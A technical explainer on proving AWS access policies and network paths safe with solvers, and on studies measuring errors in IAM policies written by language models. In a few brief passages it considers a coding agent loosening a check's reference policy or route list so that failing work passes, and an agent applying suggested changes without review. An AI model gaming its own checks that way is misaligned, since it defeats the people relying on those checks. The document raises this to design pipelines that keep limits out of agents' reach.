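public  =  (14.x.x.x allowed AND 15.x.x.x allowed)
           OR  (20.x.x.x and 21.x.x.x allowed)
```

This version leaves no numbers to add, so every solver can be used. It did better than the other version in the timing test described earlier, with seven timeouts against 13. NFA2SAT was the fastest solver on about 15% of the questions.

The proof is exact, but the definition of "public" that it tests is a judgement. The check has no information about who holds a range of addresses, so a policy that admits every subscriber of a mid-sized broadband company can pass. Two parts of AWS also disagree occasionally. If a policy opens a bucket to everyone for an action that S3 doesn't support, S3's Block Public Access treats the bucket as public in case S3 later adds the action, while Access Analyzer may not. These flaws are small, and the definition saves millions of customers from writing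 their own.

AWS also enforces the definition when someone attaches a policy to a bucket. If S3 Block Public Access is on, S3 rejects public policies. This has been the default for new buckets since April 2023, though an owner who wants a public website can switch it off for that bucket. Another of its settings restricts any bucket that already has a public policy to AWS services and the owner's own account. This can also block access the owner meant to grant. If a policy grants access to a partner company and somebody adds a statement for the general public, S3 classes the whole policy as public, and the partner loses its access too.

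### Using the old policy as the limit

Many harmful changes don't grant public access. A policy might give a contractor's account access to payroll files, or let a trainee shut down every server. The public-access check passes both. The new-access check can catch them because it tests only whether the new version allows more than the old one. Zelkova does this using the formula from the previous section for comparing two policies.

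AWS's *Introducing IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks* gives an example. The existing policy lets users start and stop a virtual machine only if its "Owner" tag matches their user name. The new version removes this condition but keeps the same actions, so a reviewer skimming for new action names would find none. The check fails because a user could now stop someone else's machine.

This check treats the old policy as correct, so a new version that stays within the old one passes even if the old one was far too broad. The check can't be used on an entirely new policy, which has no old version, and it fails every change that deliberately adds a permission, however sensible. It is therefore most useful for changes that shouldn't affect access, such as a tidy-up, and for flagging other changes for a person to review.

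When there is no old version to compare against, a security team can write one reference policy and check many new policies against it. The reference policy is still a specification, but one person writes it for the whole company. Most reference policies allow nearly everything in one statement and forbid a few dangerous combinations in another, so a new policy fails only if it allows something the reference forbids. AWS gives an example for `iam:PassRole`, the permission to hand a role to an AWS service. A developer who holds this permission for every role could start a virtual machine, hand it an administrator's role and then act as an administrator through the machine. The reference policy forbids passing any role from a group marked as sensitive. AWS publishes samples like this one but advises customers to adapt and test them, and doesn't present them as official recommendations.

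### A list of who has access

The last approach starts from the policy and works out the specification afterwards. It asks "who has access?" instead of "is this policy correct?", and the answer comes as a short list of statements that Access Analyzer calls findings. Backes, Berrueco and colleagues, in *Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies* (2020), describe how the service produces them. Their example has three statements:

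```
Allow  if the network is vpc-a or vpc-b
Allow  if the organisation is o-2
Deny   if the network is vpc-b and the organisation is not o-1
```

The policy mentions only two networks and two organisations, so it must treat all others alike. That leaves nine kinds of request:

| | o-1 | o-2 | any other organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **vpc-a** | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| **vpc-b** | allowed | denied | denied |
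| **any other network** | denied | allowed | denied |

Reporting each allowed cell would give five findings, three of which mean little more than "anyone in vpc-a". Real policies have many more attributes, and the number of cells multiplies with each one. The algorithm therefore starts with the broadest description and narrows it only when necessary. At each step, Zelkova looks for an allowed request that fits the description but none of its narrower versions. If such a request exists, the description becomes a finding.

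The search begins with the description "any network, any organisation". A request that fits this description and no narrower one would come from a network and an organisation that the policy does not name. The policy denies all such requests, so the description is too broad.

The next four descriptions each fix one attribute. "From vpc-a" is a finding because the policy allows requests from vpc-a even when they come from an organisation it never mentions. "From o-2" is a finding for the same reason. "From vpc-b" and "from o-1" are too broad. The only remaining description that the two findings don't cover is "from vpc-b and o-1". The policy allows it, so it is the third finding. The search took six questions and gives the owner three findings to read.

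Every request that the policy allows falls under at least one of the three findings, so an owner who accepts all three can accept the policy. "From o-2" also covers some requests that the policy denies, namely those that arrive through vpc-b. An exact list would need phrases like "except through vpc-b", and AWS chose a simpler list that slightly overstates access. The error is on the safe side because it may cause needless worry but doesn't hide any access that the policy allows.

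To test the method, Backes and colleagues randomly sampled 1,387 policies in use and kept the 165 with at least ten possible findings. These policies ranged from 56 to 810 lines of JSON, with a median of 91. The algorithm took less than 0.43 seconds per finding for all but one policy, which took about 2.3 seconds per finding.

Customers also need to supply what AWS calls a zone of trust, which is either a single account or a whole organisation. Access from inside the zone produces no external-access finding. The owner reviews each finding about access from outside and archives it if the access is intended. Otherwise the owner edits the policy, and the finding closes once the access is gone. AWS normally repeats the analysis within about 30 minutes of a change. Customers can preview the findings before they deploy a policy.

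Andrew Gacek, who helped build both this service and Block Public Access, compares the search to the game of twenty questions in his slides *Access Control Verification for Everyone* (2020). He also uses the phrase "pay-as-you-go specification", which fits because the owner makes small decisions one at a time instead of describing all acceptable access. Those decisions still have to be right, because archiving a finding approves the access whether the person thought about it or was only clearing a queue.

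### A change that fails, from start to finish

Suppose a company keeps its invoices in an S3 bucket that only one of its networks can read. A developer asks a coding agent to let a reporting program in a second network read them too, but doesn't give the identifier of that network. The agent edits the Terraform file like this, where a minus sign marks the line it removed and a plus sign the line it added:

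```
  resource "aws_s3_bucket_policy" "invoices" {
    bucket = "invoices"
    policy = jsonencode({
      Version   = "2012-10-17"
      Statement = [{
        Sid       = "ReadInvoices"
        Effect    = "Allow"
        Principal = "*"
        Action    = "s3:GetObject"
        Resource  = "arn:aws:s3:::invoices/*"
        Condition = {
-         StringEquals = { "aws:SourceVpc" = "vpc-91237329" }
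+         StringLike   = { "aws:SourceVpc" = "vpc-*" }
        }
      }]
    })
  }
```

The reporting program now works, but the new line lets anyone with an AWS account read the invoices from their own VPC, even though it still looks like a restriction to the company's networks.

The agent opens a pull request, and the company's pipeline runs Terraform's plan command. The check works on the plan because the source file may contain variables and references, which the plan replaces with actual values where it can. If a value won't exist until Terraform has created something, the plan marks it as unknown, and the policy may be incomplete. A small program then extracts the bucket policy from the plan as JSON. AWS points users to one called `terraform-iam-policy-validator`.

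The program sends the policy to `CheckNoPublicAccess` with the resource type `AWS::S3::Bucket`. The response has the following form, with invented wording in the two descriptive fields:

```
{ "result": "FAIL",
  "message": "The policy may grant public access.",
  "reasons": [
    { "description": "Public access in statement ReadInvoices.",
      "statementId": "ReadInvoices",
      "statementIndex": 0 } ] }
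```

The pipeline treats FAIL as an error and stops before the apply command, so the live bucket never changes. Without this check, S3 Block Public Access would reject the policy during apply, unless someone had turned it off for this bucket.

The response identifies the statement at fault but gives no example of a request that would get through. An example such as "a user in some other company's account reads `invoices/march.pdf` from `vpc-00000001`" would show a developer at once what is wrong with `vpc-*`. The solver can normally supply such a request, but the API has no field for it. AWS's *ReasonSummary* defines only three fields for each reason: a description, the statement's name and its position in the policy, counting from zero. When several statements are at fault, the checks report one at a time, so the developer or agent has to fix it and run the check again.

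If the agent replaces `vpc-*` with a list of two exact network identifiers, the public-access check passes. If the pipeline also runs `CheckNoNewAccess` against the old policy, that check fails because the second network had no access to the invoices before. It fails whether the second identifier is correct or the agent copied it from a tutorial and the network belongs to someone else. No check on the policy alone can distinguish these cases, so a person has to look at the identifier. A sensible pipeline would therefore block the merge when the public-access check fails and request human approval when only the new-access check fails. AWS recommends a similar split, with automatic approval for policies that meet the company's standards and closer inspection for the rest.

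### Where the checks run now

AWS's demonstration of such a pipeline uses CloudFormation. Each pull request triggers a comparison with a reference policy and a search for sensitive actions. In the demonstration, a deliberately bad change adds the permission `dynamodb:Delete*` and lets a machine pass on an administrator's role. The change fails both checks, and the pipeline posts the results as a comment on the pull request. A plain text search for `dynamodb:DeleteTable`, which is on the list of sensitive actions, would have missed the new permission because that string doesn't appear in the changed policy.

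The reference policy and the list are stored in a separate bucket, outside the repository. This separation matters more when an agent writes the code, because an agent that could edit both the template and the limit could make a failing check pass by loosening the limit. In the demonstration, the agent would also need access to that bucket to do this.

Developers can also run the checks before they open a pull request. The AWS extension for the Visual Studio Code editor runs policy validation and all three custom checks on CloudFormation templates, Terraform plans and plain JSON policies, and shows the results in the same panel as other coding errors. In the AWS web console, developers can compare an edited policy with the existing version, but they need the command line or the API for the other two checks, according to AWS's *Validate policies with IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks*.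 HashiCorp's integration for Terraform, which calls an outside service during a Terraform run, covers only validation, so it gives no proof about access.

AWS offers the Agent Toolkit for AWS, which has plugins for AI coding agents including Claude Code, Codex, Cursor, Devin and AWS's own Kiro. The toolkit connects an agent to AWS through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for giving agents access to outside tools, and lets it use more than 15,000 API actions across over 300 services. The custom policy checks are API actions, so an agent with the right permissions should be able to run them on a policy it has just written.

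AWS's description of the toolkit doesn't suggest that agents do this by default, and it doesn't mention Access Analyzer. It does mention packaged instructions for configuring IAM policies, and a file of standing rules telling the agent to consult current documentation and to prefer infrastructure-as-code over direct commands.

The toolkit's main safeguard lets administrators write access policies that apply only to requests an agent makes through the connection, for example to let it read production data but not change it. This stops the agent from deleting a database table itself, but not from writing a bad bucket policy into a Terraform file that a pipeline later applies under its own permissions. To catch the bad policy, a team has to put the check in the pipeline, where it runs whether or not the agent calls it.

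## How does a solver work out what a cloud network can reach?

A solver can check an access policy from its text alone, but no single text describes a whole network. Whether a stranger on the internet can connect to a database depends on the database's address, the routes of its subnet (a block of addresses within a VPC), the firewall rules on the subnet and the machine, and any gateways along the way. Different people may have written these settings, and each can look reasonable in isolation.

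*Reachability Analysis for AWS-based Networks* (Backes, Bayless and colleagues, 2019) describes Tiros, the engine AWS built to answer questions about what a network can reach. Tiros works from configuration alone, without sending packets. Its simplified model represents a packet as 104 bits of addresses, ports and protocol. This allows about 2 × 10³¹ different packets, far too many to test a network by sending them all.

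### Rules, a snapshot and a question

Tiros combines three things into one formula. The first is a set of rules for how AWS networking behaves, such as how a route table directs traffic out of a subnet. AWS writes these rules once for all customers. The second is a snapshot of one customer's network, listing its machines, subnets, routes and firewall rules. The third is a question about that network, such as "which machines can someone on the internet reach on port 22?"

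One version of the rules is in Datalog, a logic language in which a program derives new facts from known ones until nothing more follows. It has about 200 predicates and over 240 rules. Two of the rules cover SSH, the protocol for remote login:

```
canSshTunnel(A, B)  if  canSsh(A, B)
canSshTunnel(A, B)  if  canSshTunnel(A, C) AND canSshTunnel(C, B)
```

Suppose an administrator's machine can log in to a web server, and the web server can log in to a database. No firewall rule connects the administrator's machine to the database, but the solver can use the second line to derive that the machine can reach it. A reviewer who read each firewall rule separately could easily miss this route.

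### A private database with one bad rule

Suppose a small company runs a web server and a MySQL database in the same subnet, where every machine gets a public address. The database should accept connections only from the web server, on port 3306, the usual MySQL port. Someone who is having trouble connecting adds a second rule to the database's security group and forgets to remove it:

```
Internet gateway   203.0.113.6 (public)  =  10.0.0.6 (private)
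Route table        10.0.0.0/16 -> local;  0.0.0.0/0 -> internet gateway
Network ACL        allow everything
Security group     allow TCP 3306 from 10.0.0.5/32     (the web server)
                   allow TCP 3306 from 0.0.0.0/0       (the mistake)
```

The network ACL, or access control list, is a firewall for the whole subnet. The internet gateway connects the VPC to the internet and translates between public and private addresses.

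Another version of Tiros's rules turns the network into a graph. Each component is a node, and a packet can cross from one node to the next only if it meets certain conditions. Here is a simplified version for the database, with the destination address as it stands after translation:

```
internet  -> gateway     if source is a public address
gateway   -> subnet      if the network ACL allows the packet
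subnet    -> interface   if destination = 10.0.0.6
interface -> database    if protocol = TCP AND port = 3306
                         AND (source = 10.0.0.5 OR source in 0.0.0.0/0)
```

The interface is the machine's virtual network card. The solver looks for any packet values that open a complete path from the internet to the database. A TCP packet from 198.51.100.7 to port 3306 works, because that source address is public and falls within `0.0.0.0/0`. A connection also needs replies, and the route table sends those back out through the gateway.

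Without the mistaken rule, the last step would require the source to be 10.0.0.5, a private address, while the first step requires a public one. No packet can meet both conditions, which proves that nobody on the internet can open a connection to the database.

Customers can ask this question through VPC Reachability Analyzer, a service built on Tiros. Following the sample output in AWS's *Reachability Analyzer*, the service's current guide, a shortened answer would look like this:

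```
1  internet gateway    destination 203.0.113.6 becomes 10.0.0.6
2  network ACL         rule 100 allows all traffic from 0.0.0.0/0
3  security group      allows TCP 3306 from 0.0.0.0/0
4  network interface   attached to the database
```

This is a full counterexample, which the custom policy checks don't give. A developer can see that line 3 is the rule to delete.

Suppose the company had put the database in a separate subnet with no route to the internet gateway. The rule would still be a mistake, but nobody on the internet could connect to the database. A scanner that looks for `0.0.0.0/0` flags the rule in both networks, whereas Tiros finds a path only in the exposed one. The scanner's warning is still useful in the safer network, since a single new route could expose the database.

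### Three engines and their speed

Backes and colleagues tried three reasoning engines. Each needed its own translation of the networking rules, so AWS had to maintain three.

Soufflé runs the Datalog version and derives all the answers from the facts. It can also answer questions that don't involve paths, such as whether any machine in a certain subnet has the tag "Bastion". MonoSAT is an SMT solver with built-in support for graphs. It searches for a packet and a path together, as in the database example, but it can't answer the questions about tags. For the Amazon Inspector service, Backes and colleagues timed both on 10,000 randomly selected network snapshots from December 2018:

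| Time per snapshot | Soufflé | MonoSAT |
|---|---|---|
| fastest | 4.1 s | 0.8 s |
| median | 5.1 s | 1.39 s |
| 90th percentile | 5.5 s | 1.79 s |
| slowest | 45.1 s | 2.6 s |

Vampire, a general theorem prover, was too slow to include in the results. It answers a yes-or-no question by assuming the opposite and looking for a contradiction. It was slow because a network description contains long lists, and Vampire needs each list as a single statement of the form "every machine is this one, or that one, or that one", which provers of its type handle badly.

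Neither of the other two engines, MonoSAT and Soufflé, was always better at listing every open path from the internet to any machine on larger artificial networks. MonoSAT could usually handle 100,000 machines, while Soufflé usually managed 10,000 and never 100,000. But on one network of 10,000 machines, MonoSAT took almost an hour and Soufflé took 81 seconds, because the network had a huge number of different paths and MonoSAT needs a separate search for each.

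### When a connection should work but doesn't

The same engine can help a developer whose program can't connect. "No path exists", the answer the company wanted in the database example, is now the problem, and the developer needs to know which settings to change. Many tools stop at the first component that rejects a packet, so the developer has to fix that component and try again to find the next one.

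*Debugging Network Reachability with Blocked Paths*, by Bayless, Backes and colleagues, describes how Reachability Analyzer avoids this. It returns a "blocked path", which continues past each obstacle to the destination and lists every setting that would have to change for traffic to get through.

In one example, a machine without a public address can't reach the internet. It has two possible routes. The direct one fails because the machine's security group forbids traffic to the internet and because the gateway only accepts machines with a public address. The other goes through a NAT gateway, which lets private machines share its public address. That route fails only because an entry is missing from the route table.

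The solver looks for a minimal correction set, which is a set of constraints whose removal makes the formula satisfiable, but only if all of them are removed. The security-group rule and the address requirement form one such set, because restoring either would close the direct route again. The missing route forms another, smaller set by itself.

The answer should include only constraints that the customer can change. For example, a customer can edit a firewall rule but normally can't redirect traffic between two addresses inside a VPC, because AWS always keeps that traffic local. The analysis therefore starts by ignoring all the settings that the customer controls. If a path exists without them, the solver looks for a correction set among those settings only. If AWS's fixed rules still prevent a path, the analysis returns a partial path up to the first obstacle that the customer can't change.

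Bayless and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 randomly selected questions from the live service for which no path existed. The analysis returned a complete blocked path for 63.2% and a partial one for 7.4%. It returned nothing for the remaining 29.4%, mostly because the two endpoints were in networks with no connection between them, which the service detects separately. Of the complete paths, 60% had a single obstacle and 97% had at most three. Finding that no path existed took 2.1 seconds on average, and the blocked-path analysis added 0.3 seconds.

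The answers are quick and short, but these figures don't measure whether the suggested changes are good. In the example, the developer could make the connection work either by giving the machine a public address and opening its security group, or by adding one route and keeping the machine private. Bayless and colleagues leave the choice to the user, who can ask again and require a path through the NAT gateway. A coding agent told only to get the connection working might apply the first list of changes it receives.

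The current service covers only IPv4, so a "not reachable" result doesn't prove that a machine is private, since the machine may still be reachable over IPv6. When several paths exist, the service displays only the shortest, so the user has to run the analysis again after closing one. Since May 2025, users can exclude a component from the analysis. AWS's *Amazon VPC Reachability Analyzer now supports resource exclusion* (2025) gives the example of excluding a firewall, so that any path the service still finds bypasses it.

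### Checking a whole network

Reachability Analyzer needs a source and a destination. A company with hundreds of machines would rather check its whole network for anything that is open but shouldn't be, and AWS has two services for this.

In Network Access Analyzer, the customer writes a Network Access Scope, which specifies the paths to report. AWS's *Network Access Scopes in Network Access Analyzer* explains that a scope has one or more match conditions and may have exclusions. The service reports paths that meet at least one match condition and no exclusion. Conditions can refer to tags and resource types as well as individual machines. A company could therefore match every path from an internet gateway to anything tagged "database", and the scope would also cover databases added later with that tag. To check that two subnets are isolated from each other, a scope needs a match condition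 for each direction.

AWS's *How Network Access Analyzer works* (2026) lists many limitations of the service. It ignores the rules inside network firewalls, so it may report a path that a firewall blocks. It can also miss real access, because it covers only IPv4, leaves out several AWS services and omits paths that involve resources in other accounts or regions. It makes only a "best effort" to return a representative set of findings, so a customer who fixes every finding should run the analysis again. An empty result is evidence only about the parts of the network that the service can model.

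Amazon Inspector requires no specification at all. According to AWS's *Amazon Inspector finding types*, it reports any port on a virtual machine that traffic can reach from the edge of the VPC, for example through an internet gateway or a VPN. This works much like the public-access check for policies, where AWS decides in advance what is worth reporting. But Inspector can't tell which machines the customer wants to be public, so an ordinary web server produces a finding too. It runs every 12 hours, and these findings cover only virtual machines, not databases that AWS manages for the customer. The company in the example would probably learn about its mistaken rule within half a day, by which time an attacker could have found the open port. (The attacker would still need a password or permission to read the data.)

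### Can these tools check a draft?

Code from a language model starts as a draft, and the best time to find a mistake is before the network exists. The custom policy checks can do this because they take a policy as text. The network tools differ:

| Tool | What the user supplies | What it analyses |
|---|---|---|
| Reachability Analyzer | a source and a destination | existing AWS resources |
| Network Access Analyzer | a Network Access Scope | existing AWS resources |
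| Amazon Inspector | nothing | existing virtual machines |
| Batfish | a question and a folder of configuration files | the files |

None of the three AWS services can analyse a network from a Terraform plan or a CloudFormation template. Reachability Analyzer, for instance, identifies a gateway by an ID such as `igw-0797cccdc9d73b0e5`, which AWS assigns only when it creates the gateway.

Tiros works from a description of a network, so it can also check a network that is only planned. Bridgewater Associates, a large hedge fund, worked with AWS's consultants to build a system on Tiros that checks new network designs before deployment. According to Backes and colleagues, the system proves that a design contains no path through which an attacker could take data out. This was a custom project, and AWS's standard services don't offer the same thing.

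A general version would be harder to build than a policy check. A Terraform plan covers only what one set of files creates or changes. The new subnet may connect to networks that other teams manage, so the program would have to merge the plan with a snapshot of everything that already exists. It would also need placeholders for the identifiers that AWS has not assigned yet.

In *Integrating Network Connectivity Testing with Infrastructure Deployment*, published by AWS, Janicas describes a pipeline that first creates the draft network in a test environment and runs Reachability Analyzer on a list of routes. If the results match what the company intended, the pipeline deploys the network to production. The example has eight routes, four that should be open and four that should be closed.

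This catches mistakes before production, but only on the routes someone listed. Each analysis costs $0.10, so checking eight routes costs $0.80, but testing every ordered pair among 100 machines would take 9,900 analyses and cost $990 each time. The list of routes is also part of the template, but like a reference policy, it should be kept where an agent can't edit it. A test environment may also lack the connections to other networks that make the production version unsafe.

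Teams can avoid using a real AWS account by deploying to LocalStack, a program that imitates AWS on a developer's computer. NCC Group, a security company, demonstrates this with Terraform files and a tool that analyses permissions. Reachability Analyzer runs inside AWS and can't examine a LocalStack deployment.

### Batfish and configuration files

Batfish is an open-source tool that analyses networks from their configuration files. It suits physical networks well because a router's configuration file is complete before anyone installs it. Network to Code's *How Batfish Fits into Your Network Automation Plan* describes engineers using it to test changes in advance, and reports that AWS has acquired it. Researchers have used it in the same way on router configurations written by language models.

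Batfish's *Analyzing public cloud and hybrid networks* works through an AWS example similar to the private database one. The network has two public machines that should accept only SSH. The user asks whether any other TCP traffic from the internet can reach them, without naming a port or an address. Batfish finds that one machine accepts connections on port 3306, and gives an example packet with its full path through six components. Another query traces the problem to a security-group rule called "Connectivity test", which someone had presumably added for a test and forgotten to remove.

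For AWS networks, however, the snapshot consists of files that AWS's own interfaces return about existing resources. Someone could edit those files to describe a planned change, or write a program that produces them from a Terraform plan, and Batfish could then check the change before it was deployed. The result would depend on how accurately the files matched what AWS would later create. In the worked example, Batfish warns that it hasn't fully recognised some lines of the input, which its guide describes as common for new networks. A proof based on the remaining lines might not hold for the real network.

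A solver can also be used to generate the change. Sviridov, Shen and Cardoso (2024), in *AutoNet*, criticize the cloud providers' tools for finding a fault only after somebody has introduced it. Their system, developed at Huawei, takes a requirement such as "block this traffic between these two subnets" and computes the smallest set of changes that satisfies it. They report that this takes less than a second for production networks. The user still has to state the requirement precisely, but doesn't have to write the firewall rules.

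Live networks would still need checking even if drafts were checked first. An Amazon paper, *Cloud resource protection via automated security property reasoning*, notes that an application may contain millions of resources that change often after the first deployment. Somebody may also open a port by hand in the web console, and the Terraform file will no longer describe the real network.

### Has anyone tried this on code from a language model?

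No published study appears to have applied AWS's reachability tools to infrastructure code written by language models. *IaC-Guard-V* (2026) instead uses security scanners, which don't work out network paths, to check repairs made by language models. *SWE-InfraBench* (2026) runs unit tests on model-written code to check that the expected resources exist with the right settings.

*Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (2025) came closest in practice, because it deploys each model-written template to AWS to see whether it works. A reachability analysis could then have run on the deployed networks. But a successful deployment shows only that AWS accepted the template, and AWS would also accept the database with the mistaken rule.

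In *Safe Autoformalization*, Acar and Goldweber (2026), working at AWS, use language models to translate English security requirements into formulas that a solver can use. Their experiments test whether the formulas capture the requirements, not whether model-written networks satisfy them. How often a model-written network opens an unintended path is therefore unknown, although tools that can measure this have been sold for years.

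## How often do language models get policies and infrastructure code wrong?

Researchers have measured errors in the access policies and Terraform files that models write, but not in the network paths these open. The reported error rates range from 6% to 100%, largely because the tests count different things as errors. Some teams run the program and check whether AWS refuses a request. Others use a solver to compare the model's policy with a correct one, or run a scanner and count its warnings. Newer models have since replaced every commercial model tested, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often a current model would make errors. The kinds of mistake, and what each test misses, will probably stay relevant for longer.

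### Too little access and too much

A policy can refuse requests it should allow, allow requests it should refuse, or do both. The first five mistakes below come from tests of Claude Opus 4.6 by Filieri and colleagues. The last two are illustrations from *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2026).

| Mistake | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
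| placeholder left unfilled | `${BucketName}` in a resource name | AWS rejects the policy |
| missing permission | no `kms:GenerateDataKey` for an encrypted bucket | too little access |
| invented condition | `redshift-data:DbName`, a key that doesn't exist | too little access |
| wrongly guessed name | `parameter/*ConfigParameter*` for a parameter called something else | too little access |
| wildcard for a whole service | `bedrock-agentcore:*`, which covers 148 actions | too much access |
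| boundary slightly off | `project-*` instead of `project-data/*` | too much access |
| generalising from examples | every bucket with "log" in its name | too much access |

An allow statement that requires an invented condition key never applies, so it grants no access. In a deny statement, the same mistake would leave access unblocked, since the deny would never apply.

Developers soon notice the first four mistakes but not the other three, as with policies written by people. For example, `project-*` covers `project-data` as intended, but also `project-payroll`.

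### Ten small applications

Filieri and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the source code of ten small applications that use AWS, each in separate Python, Go, Java and TypeScript versions, and asked for a policy that would let each one run. They ran each version under five policies written by the model, for 200 runs per prompt. A run passed if it produced no permission errors.

The prompts differed only in their instructions about resource names. In half the tests, the model also received other project files that didn't help with writing the policy, as a coding agent might pick up whatever is open in the editor.

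| Instruction about resources | Passes, application code only | Passes, with unhelpful extra files |
|---|---|---|
| none | 25% | 19% |
| fill in every placeholder, and use `*` if unsure | 90% | 83% |
| always use `"Resource": "*"` | 90% | 88% |

The model often left placeholders in the policy, and adding a one-sentence instruction to the prompt removed most of these failures. The jump from 25% to 90% therefore has little to do with how well the model understands permissions.

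With either of the longer prompts and no extra files, nine applications passed every run and the tenth failed every run, so the 90% does not mean that any given policy has a one-in-ten chance of failing. The tenth needed `kms:GenerateDataKey`, the easily missed permission from the invoice policy, which the model included in one of 120 runs across all six setups. Asking again, or taking the best of five attempts, would hardly have helped.

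This kind of test can't detect excessive access. A policy granting full administrator rights would have passed every run, and the third prompt gets its good results partly by removing all limits on resources. Filieri and colleagues asked for a working policy rather than a minimal one to avoid making the task harder than necessary.

### Deriving a policy from the code

AWS's alternative is IAM Policy Autopilot, an open-source tool that works out a policy from a program's source code without using a language model. It always produces the same policy for the same code, as long as AWS's reference data hasn't changed. Suppose the invoice program contains this line of Python:

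```
client.put_object(Bucket=bucket, Key="march.pdf", Body=data)
```

Autopilot must first identify which service the line calls. AWS has 14,283 operation names, and 1,257 of them belong to more than one service. `TagResource` exists in 256. Both S3 and a media service called MediaStore have a `PutObject` operation, but only the S3 version takes arguments called `Bucket` and `Key`, so a `PutObject` call with those arguments must be to S3. In Java and Go, the tool can usually identify the service from the client's declared type or the imported package.

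Autopilot then looks up which IAM actions the operation may need in a reference that AWS keeps up to date. It also checks a map of calls that one service makes to another on the user's behalf. For example, `PutObject` can lead to `kms:GenerateDataKey`, so Autopilot adds that action and repeats the check on each new action until it finds no more.

Finally, Autopilot writes the policy and restricts the KMS permission to calls made through S3, as the invoice policy does. It also records the reason for every action, such as the file and line number of the call that needs it, so a reviewer can check it.

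This method passed nine of the ten applications in all four languages, including the one the model had failed on. It failed on the tenth, which uses Redshift, an AWS database service, because the map lacked an entry for a call from one part of Redshift to another. The model's policies for that application usually worked. AWS has since added the entry, but experts compile the map by hand, and another gap would cause the same kind of failure. An older tool, iamfast, which looks only at direct calls, passed one application in ten.

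### Counting unnecessary permissions

Filieri and colleagues measured excess access by dividing the number of actions in each generated policy by the number in a minimal working policy for the same application. To find the minimal policy, they started from one that worked, then kept removing actions and rerunning the application until removing any remaining action made it fail.

| Source of the policy | Actions granted, relative to the minimum | Share of needed actions included |
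|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 1.45 times | 96–97% |
| IAM Policy Autopilot | 2.2 times, or 4.4 for Python | 97% |
| best choice of AWS managed policies | 51 times | 100% |

The model did better on this measure than the tool built to replace it. The model's policies included nearly all the needed actions, and about 70% of the actions they granted were necessary. But an application fails if it lacks even one needed action, so a policy that grants 97% of them can still be useless.

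Autopilot grants more because it allows for every variation of a call. For a simple upload to S3 it grants seven actions, but the invoice program needs only two of them. The other five cover things like adding tags or setting a retention period. One of these, `s3:PutObjectAcl`, lets the program change who may read a file. The factor is higher for Python, probably because Python code doesn't declare types, so there are more calls where it's uncertain which service is being called.

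These factors understate the excess because they count actions and ignore resources. In the study, Autopilot usually couldn't determine which bucket a program would use, because programs often read the name from a setting at run time, so it wrote `arn:aws:s3:::*/*`, which covers every file in every bucket. A policy that allows uploads to every bucket gets the same count as one that allows uploads to a single bucket. The same applies to the model's policies under the prompt that required `"Resource": "*"`.

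Managed policies did poorly even though a program picked the best possible combination for each application. A developer choosing them by name would probably do worse. Either the model or Autopilot is a large improvement for a developer who would otherwise attach a managed policy.

### Twelve parts of a working chatbot

Small test programs written by an AI are an easy case for a model because they are unlikely to use services launched after its training. The second experiment used an open-source chatbot that runs on many AWS services, including databases, search and file storage. The chatbot consists of separate programs called handlers, each responding to a particular kind of event under its own role. Filieri and colleagues tested 12 handlers, from 91 to 12,299 lines of code. They replaced one handler's policy at a time on the live system, ran realistic tasks and checked the logs for refused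 requests.

Five policies were generated for each of 12 handlers with each of two prompts. With no instruction about resources, 20 of the 60 trials succeeded, and only one handler worked in all five of its trials. With an instruction to use wildcards when unsure, 56 trials succeeded, and 11 handlers worked every time.

The exception was the handler that answers all the chatbot's queries. The model correctly identified that the handler needed to read a configuration parameter, but guessed that the parameter's name would contain "ConfigParameter". The deployment tool had generated the real name, `CFN-SharedConfig358B4A20-6LBjNlmyRxpN`. Nobody could have worked that out from the source code, though an agent with access to the live account could have looked it up.

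Autopilot also got 11 of the 12 handlers to work and failed on the same one, but for a different reason. The handler reads the parameter through a helper library, and Autopilot recognises only direct calls to AWS. It therefore left out `ssm:GetParameter`, and 12 of the handler's 16 test tasks failed.

The number of actions in these policies gives a less tidy picture than the ten small applications did:

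| Handler | Developers | Model, wildcard prompt | Autopilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| handle uploads | 88 | 36 | 60 |
| delete a document | 79 | 29 | 60 |
| answer chat requests | 339 | 211 | 70 |
| create an Aurora workspace | 22 | 186 | 60 |
| crawl web pages | 84 | 188 | 61 |

Across all 12 handlers, the model's policies contained 1.4 times as many actions as Autopilot's. Three handlers account for most of the model's total, because the model covered whole services with a wildcard. On the other nine combined, it granted 229 actions and Autopilot granted 395. The model usually granted fewer actions than Autopilot, but occasionally granted far too many.

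Developers at AWS wrote the chatbot's original policies, and in nine of 12 cases those policies granted more actions than the model's did. Some of the extra permissions may serve tasks that the test didn't include. Overall, the developers' policies had 1.6 times as many actions as Autopilot's. Filieri and colleagues summarise this as about 60% fewer permissions for Autopilot, but a ratio of 1.6 is about 38% fewer.

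AWS's public-access check wouldn't have caught any of this excess, since it doesn't apply to policies attached to roles. A team could use `CheckAccessNotGranted` to look for particular dangerous actions, but a wildcard over an unlisted service would pass.

### When the model edits the tool's policy

Coding assistants such as Claude Code, Cursor and Kiro can call Autopilot through the Model Context Protocol and put its policy into the infrastructure code they write. AWS warns in its launch post for Autopilot that the assistant may change the policy in the process, for example by replacing a wildcard with a specific bucket. This can improve the policy, because the assistant has often just created the bucket and can refer to it.

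In the post's own demonstration, the assistant, Cline, introduces an error into a valid policy. Autopilot produces a policy that allows uploads to `arn:aws:s3:::*/*`, and Cline narrows this in its CloudFormation template to `${SecureUploadBucket}/*`. CloudFormation replaces the part in braces with the bucket's plain name, so the result lacks the `arn:aws:s3:::` prefix that IAM requires. (`${SecureUploadBucket.Arn}/*` would have worked.) The mistake is harmless because deployment would fail at once.

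Filieri and colleagues tested the model and the tool separately and left testing them together for later work, so there are no error rates for the combination. Autopilot can now be more specific by matching calls in the program with resources defined in Terraform to find their real names. Since August 2026, it has also been able to read a Terraform plan and write the policy that the deployment itself needs, according to AWS's *IAM Policy Autopilot now supports Terraform plan files* (2026).

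### Rebuilding a policy from its own description

A solver can find requests that a policy wrongly allows or wrongly denies, including errors that no test run would trigger, but it needs a correct policy for comparison. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers used existing policies for this. They had a model describe each policy in English, then had the same model write a policy from that description in a new conversation. A solver then checked whether the original and the rebuilt policy allowed the same requests. They did this for 587 AWS policies, most of them variations on 41 that people had posted on user forums.

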